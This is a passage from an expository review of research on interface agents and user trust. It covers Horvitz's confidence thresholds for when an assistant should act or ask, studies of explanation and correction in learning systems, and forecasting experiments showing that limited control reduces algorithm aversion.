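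If the agent goes ahead, it looks for a date and time in the message, opens the calendar and fills in a draft appointment, which the user can edit before saving. If it can't work out a specific day, it shows the most relevant week or month instead. Horvitz thought it was better to do less and get it right than to make a precise guess that the user would have to undo.

A wrong guess by LookOut therefore usually opens an unwanted window, while a wrong reply from the meeting agent goes out to other people. The two agents could need very different confidence thresholds, and Horvitz showed how to calculate one.

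He considers four outcomes, because the user either wants the service or doesn't, and the agent either acts or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. The values below are invented for illustration.

| | User wants the service | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the service. The expected utility of acting is the average of the two values in the top row, weighted by their probabilities: 1.0*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*). The expected utility of doing nothing is 0.6*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*). The two are equal at a threshold value of *p*, above which acting is better.

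Horvitz leaves the solution to the reader, and it has a simple form. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when the user wants the service, here 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. Let *C* be the cost of acting when they don't, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Acting gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. This gives the threshold:

*p** = *C* / (*C* + *B*)

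With these figures, *p** is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6, so the agent should act if it is more than 60% sure that the user wants the service.

The threshold rises when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted window then does more harm. It falls when the screen is larger, because there is more room for the window, and when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm.

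### When to ask first

The agent's third option is to ask the user a question. Asking is less harmful than taking an unwanted action, but less useful than doing the right thing immediately. Suppose asking has a utility of 0.9 if the user wants the service and 0.7 if they don't.

Asking instead of doing nothing gains 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 when the user wants help and loses 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 when they don't. As before, this means asking is better once the probability that the user wants help exceeds 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. Acting instead of asking gains 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 when the user wants help and loses 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 when they don't, so acting is better once that probability exceeds 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83.

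The agent should therefore do nothing below 0.25, ask between 0.25 and 0.83, and act above 0.83. Being able to ask raises the threshold for acting from 0.6 to 0.83. If questions are annoying enough, asking is never the best choice. With utilities of 0.7 and 0.6 for asking, for example, either acting or doing nothing is better at every probability, so the agent should go back to the single threshold of 0.6.

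These thresholds resemble tell-me and do-it but can be set differently. Users of the meeting agent choose its thresholds by looking at its record. LookOut can calculate them from utilities, which have default values that users can change, or users can set the two thresholds directly.

### What cheap undo changes

Suppose LookOut gains a button that removes an unwanted appointment with one click, and this cuts the loss in utility from a wrong action from 0.6 to 0.3. The utility of acting when the user doesn't want help then rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If the agent can only act or do nothing, its threshold for acting falls from 0.6 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4) = 0.43. If it can also ask, it still starts asking at 0.25 but starts acting at 0.67 instead of 0.83, so it asks less often and acts more often.

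This calculation assumes that the user notices every mistake. If they notice only half, and the mistakes they miss still cost 0.6, the average cost is 0.45 and the threshold is 0.53.

The calculation also treats each decision separately. At a threshold of 0.43, an agent that is 45% sure will act, although the user probably doesn't want it to. That may be sensible for a single message, because the mistake does little harm and the help is valuable. But after a week of such mistakes, the user may switch the agent off and lose the good suggestions too. The designer can account for this in Horvitz's formula by including the loss of trust in the harm of a wrong action, but would have to know how large that loss is.

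### Help at the wrong moment

LookOut could correctly predict what the user wanted but offer it too early. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service themselves. They waited longer on longer messages, though the delay levelled off for very long ones. LookOut uses this pattern to delay its offers, and it can learn an individual's timing. It handles one message at a time, so it doesn't have to decide when to pause for a check in the middle of a long task.

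If the user doesn't answer LookOut's question, the program waits for a while, makes an apologetic gesture and disappears. It waits longer when it estimates a higher probability that the user wants help. In one mode, an animated character asks the question. Horvitz had in mind a courteous butler who can tell when someone is too busy to reply.

Users who don't want interruptions can run LookOut manually. A red tick on its icon then shows when it would have acted, and pointing at the icon shows a summary of what it would have done. Users can see these predictions without having to respond, so they could watch them for a week and then decide whether to trust LookOut with more. Horvitz reports no study of whether people did this, how often they accepted LookOut's help or whether it saved them time.

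Microsoft's Office Assistant, an animated paper clip called Clippit, reached far more people. Schiaffino and Amandi (2004) report in *User–interface agent interaction* that Microsoft responded to complaints by making the assistant easier to hide in Office 2000 and turning it off by default in Office XP. They present it as a warning to designers, along with the case of a user who abandons an agent because it keeps interrupting with irrelevant information. They rely on press reports and don't distinguish the effect of the help's timing from that of its quality or of dislike for the character. The Clippit case shows that users can reject an agent even when ignoring it takes little effort, but it can't show how much improving the timing would have helped.

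### Is the confidence accurate?

Both systems depend on the agent's certainty matching how often it is right. When LookOut gives a message a probability of 0.7, the user should want the calendar for about seven in ten such messages. If the probability is too high, the agent acts when it should ask, even though its calculation is correct.

Horvitz first trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If LookOut then gives a message a 0.9 probability of being relevant, the message is nine times as likely to be relevant as irrelevant, assuming both kinds are equally common, as they were in training. But suppose only one message in ten is relevant in a real inbox. Irrelevant messages are then nine times as common, so the true probability is 0.5. With the utilities used earlier, LookOut would act when it should ask. Horvitz does not describe a correction, but LookOut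 keeps learning from the user's own messages, which should reduce the error.

The meeting agent's confidence measures how closely the remembered examples agree, so the figure of 0.94 for the weekly meeting doesn't mean that 94% of such predictions are right. The planned graph would let users check how often the predictions are right, which is a strength of the design, but the evidence for each threshold would build up slowly. If a user has seen twelve predictions above her do-it threshold and all were correct, an agent that was wrong one time in five would still produce such a run about 7% of the time. Because she sets separate thresholds for accepting, declining and rescheduling, she has even fewer examples for each.

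The agent can also be confident because it lacks a relevant detail. If the user has always accepted the Thursday meeting but her child is ill this week, the agent will still accept, because all the examples it remembers are acceptances. Its explanation will cite the right past meetings but won't warn her, because the reason to decline isn't in the calendar.

### Does anyone know the costs?

A threshold also depends on how much a mistake or an interruption matters to a particular person. Schiaffino and Amandi surveyed 42 people aged 21 to 50. A few had built agents, most had used some, and about a quarter knew only the assistants in Microsoft Office. Respondents reported their own views, and those who hadn't experienced a situation answered from their expectations. The paper counts 39 men and 13 women, a total of 52 rather than 42, so small differences in its percentages deserve little weight.

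Of the respondents, 76% accepted interruptions if the matter was relevant, 10% said they didn't mind them, and 14% would not tolerate them at all. Two thirds preferred to be told that the agent had a suggestion before seeing it, while the rest wanted to see it directly. A single default penalty for asking a question would therefore suit some of these people badly.

They were more wary of agents that act for them:

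| When would you let an agent act by itself? | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Only if I am sure what it is doing | 45% |
| Only if I ask it to | 36% |
| Only in certain situations | 15% |
| Never | 4% |
| Always | 0% |

The most common condition concerns what the user knows about the action, which neither agent's threshold directly addresses. With a do-it threshold of 0.95, the agent acts only when it is confident, but the user may still not know what it is about to do. A preview could matter more than a stricter threshold to people who set this condition, though the survey didn't test whether they would delegate more if they had one.

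The answers also depended on the question. When Schiaffino and Amandi asked which kinds of help people would allow, only 22% included autonomous actions. About half would allow warnings and suggestions but no actions, and 27% would allow only warnings unless they asked for more. Yet in the table, 96% would let an agent act under some condition. This may be partly because the conditions included acting only on request, which is hardly autonomous.

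Both systems let users set their own thresholds, which could accommodate such differences, and some respondents asked for this. But 40% could not name situations in which they would clearly prefer one kind of help to another, and most of these had less experience of agents. They would find it hard to choose a threshold for each action, and probably harder to put a number on the harm of an unwanted appointment. Schiaffino and Amandi proposed that the agent learn each user's preferences about being helped, including the confidence it needs for each kind of help, the same way it learns their preferences about meetings.

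Those preferences may also change as people get used to an agent. In the survey, 90% said they tolerated mistakes more readily at the start than after long use. This suits an agent that makes most of its mistakes while it is still learning, but it also means that the penalty for a mistake should rise over time. In the earlier example, raising the penalty from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the threshold for acting from 0.43 to 0.6. Maes and Kozierok expected users to hand over more as the agent improved, but an agent whose accuracy has levelled off may need to become more cautious with long-standing users.

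## Learning assistants that explain themselves and take corrections

CALO was an experimental office assistant that learned from its users. Researchers had done little to find out what makes people trust such an agent, so Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton interviewed CALO's test users for *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (2008). Users wanted to know what CALO was doing and why, and where its information came from. They also wanted to check its work before letting it act alone, and some felt that it ignored what they told it. The researchers found eight themes in the answers and concluded that explanations could address most of the users' concerns.

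These findings show what users said they wanted, not whether they chose to delegate tasks. Explanations alone could not resolve the complaint about being ignored, because a user who corrects a clearly explained mistake and sees it again the next day learns only that correcting is a waste of time.

### Learning which corrections an agent can use

A correction may be true but useless to the agent. In *Teaching Agents to Learn*, Maulsby and Witten (1997) asked people to teach an agent called Turvy to reformat a bibliography. A researcher behind a curtain played Turvy, within fixed limits on what it could understand and which features of the text it could detect.

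In a pilot with four people, Turvy didn't describe its guesses, and the participants didn't know how to answer when it asked what was different about a troublesome entry. In the main study, with seven people, Turvy described what it was looking for as it worked, such as the word before the first colon. The participants then began to describe names and titles in the same terms.

One user wanted a heading with each author's last name, but the agent, Turvy, selected only "Lehn" from "Kurt van Lehn". She selected both words and explained that they made up his last name, which didn't help because Turvy had no concept of a last name. Turvy then pointed to "van" and suggested looking for a lowercase word, and she hesitantly agreed. Maulsby and Witten concluded that an agent should propose a guess instead of asking the user what is relevant.

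The Turvy study reports that all the participants would use such a system if it were real, though it also mentions one person who refused to work with Turvy at all. Participants thought it would be foolhardy to leave the agent unsupervised. They knew that a human was playing it, and most said this made them more confident that it would understand speech, so they may be less willing to use real software.

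### Fifteen minutes on how a music recommender reasons

In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested whether people correct an agent better if someone first teaches them how it works. They built AuPair, an internet radio service with about 36,000 songs. A user started a station by naming an artist, then corrected its choices by rating songs, giving a reason ("too mellow, play something more energetic") or setting general rules, such as never playing songs from the 1980s.

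All 62 participants had a 15-minute tutorial on using AuPair. Thirty of them had another 15 minutes on its reasoning, including how it decided that two artists were similar and where it found the words that describe them. Knowing this could help them steer the station better, for example by choosing a specific term such as "Merseybeat" over a broad one such as "oldies". Participants then used AuPair at home for five days.

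The trained group did better on a test of how AuPair would respond to various corrections, on both the first and last days. Five days of use didn't significantly improve either group's average score. Yet as the untrained group became more familiar with AuPair, their confidence that they understood it rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about the same as the trained group's.

Training did not make people significantly more satisfied with the music. People whose understanding improved most during the five days were more likely to say that correcting AuPair had been worth the effort, but this improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in answers. The link between improved understanding and satisfaction fell just short of statistical significance.

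Trained participants whose understanding improved more also made more corrections, but the two were unrelated among untrained participants. Kulesza and colleagues take this as a sign that better understanding led to better correcting. Correcting could also have improved understanding, since people who already know roughly how an agent reasons may learn more from seeing what their corrections do. Those whose understanding improved most also spent less time with AuPair. Kulesza and colleagues interpret this as efficiency, but the measure included listening time, so these participants may just have played less music.

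Some dissatisfaction came from gaps in AuPair's music library, which users couldn't fix by correcting its reasoning. The library covered about 5,300 artists, and some participants wanted songs it didn't have.

### Editing the explanation itself

AuPair's users learned about its reasoning in a tutorial and made their corrections separately. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, combined explanation and correction in EluciDebug, which looked like an email program and sorted messages about hockey and baseball into folders. Its explanation included a list of all the words it used as evidence, with a bar for each folder showing how strongly the word counted toward that folder. Users could correct the system by adding words, removing them or dragging the bars up and down.

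Suppose EluciDebug has put a message about the Stanley Cup, a hockey trophy, in the baseball folder. The message contains two words from the list, "stanley" and "run". The correction goes as follows:

1. The user opens the message and sees which words led to the prediction. "Run" appears in large type in the colour for baseball, and "stanley" in smaller type in the colour for hockey.
2. She finds "stanley" in the list of words and drags its hockey bar upwards.
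3. EluciDebug recalculates its predictions for all messages. This one moves to hockey, and a grey background marks the change. Arrows show where confidence has risen or fallen, and by how much.
4. If other messages have moved to the wrong folder, she can undo the change. She can undo as many changes as she likes.

EluciDebug estimates how likely a word is in a folder from the number of times it has occurred there. It adds one imaginary occurrence of every word, so that a word it has not yet seen in a folder doesn't get a probability of zero. Dragging a bar up adds more imaginary occurrences. The estimate is:

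(real + imaginary occurrences of the word) ÷ (real + imaginary occurrences of all listed words)

In this invented example, the list has ten words. Each folder has the same number of messages and contains 30 real occurrences of the listed words. The user's correction raises the number of imaginary occurrences of "stanley" in the hockey folder from one to six.

| | Hockey, before | Hockey, after | Baseball |
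|---|---|---|---|
| "stanley" | (1 + 1)/40 = 0.050 | (1 + 6)/45 = 0.156 | (0 + 1)/40 = 0.025 |
| "run" | (0 + 1)/40 = 0.025 | (0 + 1)/45 = 0.022 | (2 + 1)/40 = 0.075 |
| Both words, multiplied | 0.00125 | 0.00346 | 0.00188 |

The correction raises the probability of hockey from 0.00125/(0.00125 + 0.00188), or 40%, to 65%. If the user had just moved the message to the hockey folder, EluciDebug would have learned the right answer but not the reason for it, and might have counted the sender's name as evidence for hockey.

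The correction also has to last. As the user files more messages, the real occurrences would gradually outweigh the six imaginary ones, so EluciDebug increases the imaginary occurrences in proportion. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study of learning thermostats in which people stopped giving feedback to a system that seemed to ignore it.

### What editing the explanation achieved

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people thirty minutes to make EluciDebug's predictions as accurate as possible. Each person started with five messages in each folder and 1,185 still to sort. Forty people used the full version, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only assign messages to folders.

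| Average per person | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Messages assigned to a folder | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 61 | – |
| Final accuracy score (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Improvement in the score per action | 0.0034 | 0.0016 |
| Final score if the program uses every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Each action produced about twice as much gain with explanations, but people with explanations took fewer actions in the same thirty minutes, about 108 against 182. Multiplying the averages gives a total gain of roughly 0.37 with explanations and 0.29 without, a difference of about a quarter.

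The result reverses in the last row, where Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the predictions using every word in the assigned messages instead of a short list. People who had only assigned messages then had the better predictions. They had supplied almost four times as many examples. Three people with explanations assigned no messages at all, and Kulesza and colleagues suspect that the editing tools distracted them from this simpler method. Editing an explanation works best when there are few examples, as when a user sets up a new folder.

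People with explanations also scored higher on a test of how the program worked, with 15.8 out of 24 against 10.4 for the others. But only they had a list of important words during the test, like the one in EluciDebug, so part of the difference may come from reading the list rather than from understanding the program better. Neither group learned much about the other factor the program considered, the number of messages in each folder. The explanation showed this number but gave users no direct way to edit it.

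These results support the idea that an explanation helps only if it points to something the user can change and the change has a visible, lasting effect. The experiment can't separate these conditions, because it tested the explanation, the editing tools and the arrows together.

Even an efficient correction takes a while to save as much time as it took to make. The 108 actions in thirty minutes took about 17 seconds each, including reading time. If moving a wrongly sorted message takes five seconds, and the accuracy score is the share of messages sorted correctly, an average correction saves 0.0034 × 5 = 0.017 seconds per future message. It therefore takes about 1,000 messages to recover the 17 seconds. The first few corrections improved the predictions most, so they would recover their time sooner. For someone who gets twenty messages a day on these topics, many of the later corrections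 would not be worth making.

### False alarms, misses and a slider

Kulesza's participants were assigned to correct the agent, but Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, studied people who were trying to get through their email. Their Scheduling Assistant highlighted sentences that seemed to ask for a meeting. Clicking a highlight filled in the date and time for a calendar entry, much as LookOut had done, and users could ignore wrong highlights.

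Kocielnik and colleagues deliberately made the assistant less accurate than the roughly 75% that people in pretests had expected. Both versions were right on only ten of twenty emails. One version's errors were mostly false alarms, and the other's were mostly missed requests. Of the 400 recruits, 325 remained after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks.

| | More false alarms | More misses |
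|---|---|---|
| Requests correctly highlighted | 5 | 5 |
| Other emails correctly left alone | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
| Missed requests | 2 | 8 |
| Accuracy as users judged it | 71% | 58% |
| Acceptance, out of 7 | 5.65 | 5.12 |

Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because designers commonly believe that false alarms annoy people more than missed requests. They suggest that the effort needed to recover from each kind of mistake explains the preference. A user can glance at a wrong highlight and move on, but has to find a missed request by reading carefully and then schedule the meeting by hand. This fits Horvitz's calculation, in which an agent should act on less certain predictions when a wrong action does little harm.

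The first version had seven meeting requests and the second had thirteen, counting both correct highlights and misses. People using the second version therefore had more meetings to schedule as well as less help, and the extra meetings may be part of why they liked it less.

Some participants saw one of three introductions before using the assistant. An accuracy indicator showed that the assistant was right about half the time. An explanation showed four example sentences, with the assistant's decision on each and the words that influenced it. A slider let participants choose between fewer detections with more misses and more detections with more false alarms.

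In an earlier study with usable responses from 116 participants, each introduction changed expectations as intended. The indicator stated 50% accuracy, and people who saw it still expected about 68%, compared with 79% for the rest. The explanation raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 5.4 to 5.9 out of 7, and the slider raised their sense of control from 4.7 to 5.6.

In the main study, the introductions made no significant difference for people whose assistant mostly made false alarms. Among those whose assistant mostly missed requests, acceptance fell after use by 0.81 points with no introduction, 0.17 with the slider and 0.29 with the indicator, though the evidence for the indicator's effect was weaker. The explanation made no significant difference. The slider group had only 18 people and the indicator group 16, and the three introductions did not differ significantly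 from each other, so the results don't establish that control works better than explanation.

The slider's effect is some evidence against the idea that a control helps because it changes something. Kocielnik and colleagues assigned people to one of the two versions at random, so the slider apparently did not affect which mistakes they then saw. People may accept an agent more readily because they could adjust it, even if the adjustment does nothing. This effect might wear off once they noticed that the adjustment did nothing, and these participants spent only about five minutes on the emails.

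Acceptance rose and the explanation made people feel they understood more, but the introductions improved neither the accuracy nor the speed of their work.

### Trust after explanations and after corrections

Explanations can also help people adjust their trust appropriately. In an experiment in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), people watched a program learn to classify pictures over five rounds of questions and feedback. The correct rule for classifying a picture depended on its top two corners. In some sessions, explanations highlighted the parts of the picture the program relied on.

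| What people saw | Believed it had learned the right rule | Believed its predictions were correct |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 35% | 65% |
| Explanations that settled on the right corners | 65% | 77% |
| Explanations that never did | 12% | 29% |

The explanations helped calibrate trust by raising it in a program that had learned the right rule and lowering it in one that hadn't. The task made this easy because people could compare a highlighted corner with one simple rule. The reasons for filing an email are rarely so clear, and more detail can lead people to overlook mistakes, as happened in experiments on transparent forecasting models.

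Giving corrections, however, can lower users' trust in a system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, asked people to correct a simulated system that detected objects in photographs. Those who gave feedback trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when it improved in response. Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, extended this work with three experiments and found the same drop for tasks with an objectively correct answer.

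One likely reason is that people have to attend closely to each mistake they correct but can accept correct results without effort, so mistakes may seem more common than they are. If the system is improving, this loss of trust makes users' trust less well calibrated, much as algorithm aversion does. A designer who measured only trust might decide to remove the correction feature, even though it made the system better.

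Removing users' ability to correct a system that explains itself would also frustrate them. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of research on correcting language-processing programs, cites a 2020 study by Alison Smith-Renner and colleagues in which people were most frustrated when they could see an explanation but had no way to give feedback. Explanations of a poor model show users its faults, and users who can't respond have to watch the model repeat those faults.

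### When people preferred less control

Some people would rather not be asked before a system acts. *Pros and Cons of Controllability* (Jameson and Schwarzkopf, 2002) tested this on a conference website where users made a list of talks to attend. Two versions of the site recommended more talks on similar topics. One replaced its recommendations automatically whenever the user changed the list, and the other waited until the user clicked an "Update" button. A third version made no recommendations.

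Eighteen men, all but one of them students, used each version for seven minutes to find talks for an imaginary colleague. They found about as many relevant talks without recommendations as with either kind.

People had no clear overall preference between updating with a button and automatic updating. With the button, they saw 30% as many updates and 59% as many recommendations, but they accepted as many recommendations as with automatic updating and rejected as many. The extra recommendations in the automatic version mostly went unanswered, often because a new set replaced them before the user had looked at them.

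The people who liked the button had different reasons. One hated having information appear by itself. He asked for one update and dealt with all three of its recommendations, but in the automatic version he dealt with only four of eight. Another thought the recommendations were poor and didn't want them on the screen. He could ignore them in either version, but in the automatic one they still took up space and slowed the site down.

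Those who preferred automatic updating mostly saw clicking the button as an extra task. One said that clicking it after every change took too much time, and he liked knowing that the recommendations always reflected his latest choices. Another pointed out that anyone not in the habit of clicking would miss talks. A third forgot about the recommendations while using the version with the button and made his whole list by hand.

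For him, having control meant not using the agent at all. A control that users must remember to use can lead to disuse, as APE's separate suggestion window did. Automatic updating avoids this, but in this study it also removed recommendations that people might have wanted to consider. The mistakes were harmless here, so the preference for less control may not extend to an agent that sends replies or deletes files.

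Jameson and Schwarzkopf considered letting users switch between the two versions, which the most successful participant said he would like best. They doubted that most users could or would weigh everything that affects the choice, such as how accurate the recommendations have become and how many are still waiting. They suggested that the site could estimate the value of each update and make the update only if that value exceeded a threshold set by the user. This would spare users the clicking, but they would again have to choose a threshold.

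## Forecasting experiments that separate control from transparency

The experiments with EluciDebug and the Scheduling Assistant did not settle whether understanding an algorithm or controlling it does more to make people accept it. Other researchers have separated the two in simpler tasks, where a person forecasts a number and decides whether to rely on a statistical model. Much of this work concerns algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it err.

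### Losing confidence after an error

Statistical models usually forecast better than people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies on health and behaviour in which the models did 10% better on average. Yet people often prefer human forecasters. A driver who picks a slow route to work will probably dismiss the mistake, but may stop trusting a satellite navigation device that picks the same route.

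In the first of the five studies, 361 people played a business school admissions officer and forecast how well real students had done there. Some people made 15 practice forecasts, some saw the model's forecasts for 15 students, some did both and some did neither. Those who made or saw forecasts learned the student's actual result after each one. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the actual result.

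Across the five studies, people who had seen the model perform were less confident in it and chose it less often, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Most people who knew nothing about its performance chose it. Some loss of confidence is reasonable, because anyone who expected a perfect model should think less of it after an error, but it is a mistake to switch to a worse forecaster.

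*Algorithmic appreciation or aversion* (2023) reports three experiments in which 451 people tended to favour algorithmic advice overall and showed aversion only in some circumstances. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, describe the evidence as mixed. Researchers also define algorithm aversion differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counts every rejection of correct advice as aversion, a definition closer to what Parasuraman and Riley called disuse. In that study, members of the public and people at the US Military Academy identified aeroplanes with algorithmic advice, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

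### Permission to change the forecast

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could try to correct its errors. In a university laboratory, 288 people forecast the percentile scores of 20 real high-school students on a maths test. The researchers gave them nine facts about each student and told them that a model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

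Three groups chose between the model's forecasts and their own:

| What people could do if they chose the model | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% |
| Replace up to 10 of its 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

They made this choice before seeing any of the model's forecasts, so they were responding to the offer of control rather than to a forecast that looked wrong.

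Participants earned a $5 bonus if their forecasts were within five percentiles of the truth on average. The bonus fell by $1 for each further five percentiles of error, so an average error above 25 earned nothing. The model's average error of 17.5 earned $2. In a later study with the same task, people who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5, which would have earned $1. Refusing the model therefore cost a typical person about a dollar. Participants knew the model's average error but not their own, so those who refused it may have done so as much from overconfidence in themselves as from aversion to the algorithm.

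The groups with some control made smaller errors and earned more. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to how many people used the model. The group with no control was no worse at forecasting, but more of its members forecast without the model.

Instead of making a choice, a fourth group saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for people who forecast without seeing it. Nobody in this group had an average error above 28 percentiles, whereas some people in the other groups made much larger errors. Seeing the forecast apparently drew people towards it, which helped because the model was good. A visible prediction can also draw people towards a mistake. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes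 two experiments in which people judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system, and incorrect support affected their judgements.

### How much control people needed

The second study tested how small the permitted adjustment could be. Dietvorst and colleagues recruited 816 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them the same forecasting job with a bonus of up to 50 cents.

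| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Cutting the permitted adjustment by 80% did not detectably change how many people chose the model. With about 200 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference of several percentage points. Dietvorst and colleagues also note that a limit of one percentile might deter people, and a limit of 20 might attract more.

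A limit of two percentiles allows very little correction. If the model predicts the 60th percentile for a student who scored in the 20th, the user can lower the forecast only to the 58th. People did not use all the control they had, although those with a limit of ten percentiles wanted to move the forecasts by five on average.

The effect also occurs with human forecasts. In a further experiment, being able to adjust forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share of people choosing the algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another participant's from 21% to 41%. People may want some control over advice from any source they know to be fallible.

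In the first two studies, people who could adjust the model's forecasts saw each one, but those who couldn't adjust them made their own forecasts without seeing the model's. Some may have preferred the adjustable model partly because they would see what it predicted. These studies therefore can't fully separate the effect of being able to correct forecasts from the effect of seeing them.

### Choosing again after feedback

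The third study comes closer to separating control from transparency. Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 people to one of three methods for making ten forecasts with a model. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to ten percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. This time, the people who couldn't adjust the forecasts saw every one, but they were less satisfied with their method than people in the other two groups. People who could make limited adjustments were about as satisfied as those who could adjust freely.

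Everyone then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for ten more forecasts. More than 80% of each group chose to use the model in some form, although the 2015 experiments suggested that this feedback would drive people away from it. About half of those who had adjusted the model's forecasts chose to do so again, whether or not their adjustments had been limited.

Of the people who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30% now chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it that way. Control may have improved the first group's opinion of the model. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge another possible reason. People who had only watched the model received no feedback on forecasts of their own, so they had not learned how hard the task was.

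In the second round, the average errors were as follows:

| Method people chose | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

People chose these methods themselves, so better forecasters may have preferred some of them. But the researchers randomly offered people either limited or free adjustment. Those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors as a group and earned more, which is stronger evidence that the limit helped.

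### When acceptance improves the result

Control can improve the average result even if people make the model's forecasts worse. Let *M* be the model's average error and *H* the average error of people forecasting alone. Let *u*₀ be the share of people who use the model when they can't change it, and *u*₁ the share who use it when they can. If their adjustments add *d* to the model's error, the average error across everyone is:

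- without control: *u*₀*M* + (1 − *u*₀)*H*
- with control: *u*₁(*M* + *d*) + (1 − *u*₁)*H*

Control reduces the average error when *d* is less than (1 − *u*₀/*u*₁)(*H* − *M*). With *u*₀ = 0.47 and *u*₁ = 0.70 from the second study, and *M* = 18.2 and *H* = 24.5 from the third, the limit is (1 − 0.47/0.70) × 6.3, or about 2.1 percentiles. This estimate combines figures from two studies and assumes that people who used the model only because they had control would otherwise have forecast as badly as those who still worked alone.

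If users can adjust each forecast by at most two percentiles, they can't add more than two percentiles to the model's error, so control improves the result even if they make every forecast as bad as the limit allows. Free adjustment is riskier, because people who chose it had an average error about two percentiles higher than those who left the model's forecasts unchanged. That would cancel almost all the benefit of persuading more people to use the model.

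### Control over the result or over the design

People could also influence a model before it makes forecasts, by changing how it works. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of influence. At a German university, 157 students forecast a share price in ten rounds from four factors, such as the mood of investors. They earned up to €1.20 a round and could use a program whose forecasts had earned at least half that amount in seven of ten past cases.

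| Influence over the program | Chose the program | Average error of those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | €13.40 |
| Adjust each forecast by up to €5 | 69% | €13.52 |
| Set the weight of investors' mood once | 58% | €13.30 |

Students who relied on their own forecasts were off by €18.28. The share price averaged €100, so the students who could adjust the program's forecasts could move them by about 5% either way. They used less than half of that range, changing the forecasts by €2.11 on average, and their changes made the forecasts only slightly less accurate.

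This replicates the earlier effect of limited adjustment in a different task. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that people want the final say over results, because the effect of setting the weight was not statistically significant. But each group had only 52 or 53 people, and the gap between 69% and 58% could also easily be due to chance. The researchers had told the students that investors' mood mattered less than the other three factors, which may have made setting the weight seem unimportant.

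*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) reports experiments with participants recruited through Mechanical Turk and Prolific. People were more willing to use a model if they could choose which algorithm the researchers would train, but not if they could change the model's inputs. Giving people control over both the model's design and its result did not make them more willing to use it than giving them control over only one.

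Cheng and Chouldechova only partly confirmed the earlier finding about adjusting results, and they note that it is difficult to reproduce. Several experiments support the effect of limited adjustment well, but its size may depend on the participants and the task.

### Transparency and adjustability together

Participants in the original experiments knew which facts the model used but not how it used them. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) varied whether participants knew how the model used the facts, and separately whether they could adjust its forecasts. The 280 participants forecast how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, using the time, type of day, weather, temperature, humidity and wind speed. A model made the same forecasts, and the researchers told participants that its average error was about 80 bicycles.

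The model adds a separate contribution from each factor to a starting value:

forecast = starting value + *f*₁(time) + *f*₂(type of day) + … + *f*₆(wind speed)

In an invented example, the model starts at 190 bicycles, adds 160 because it is five in the afternoon, and subtracts 50 for rain, predicting 300 if the other factors add nothing. Each factor contributes separately, so one chart per factor can show everything the model has learned about that factor. About half of the participants saw these six charts.

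In each half, some people had to accept or refuse the model's forecasts unchanged, others could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles, and others could use them freely. The free-use groups did not have to choose whether to use the model, so only 180 people made that choice.

| Comparison | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Could adjust by up to 50 | 73.9% |
| Could not adjust | 51.1% |
| Saw the charts | 63.9% |
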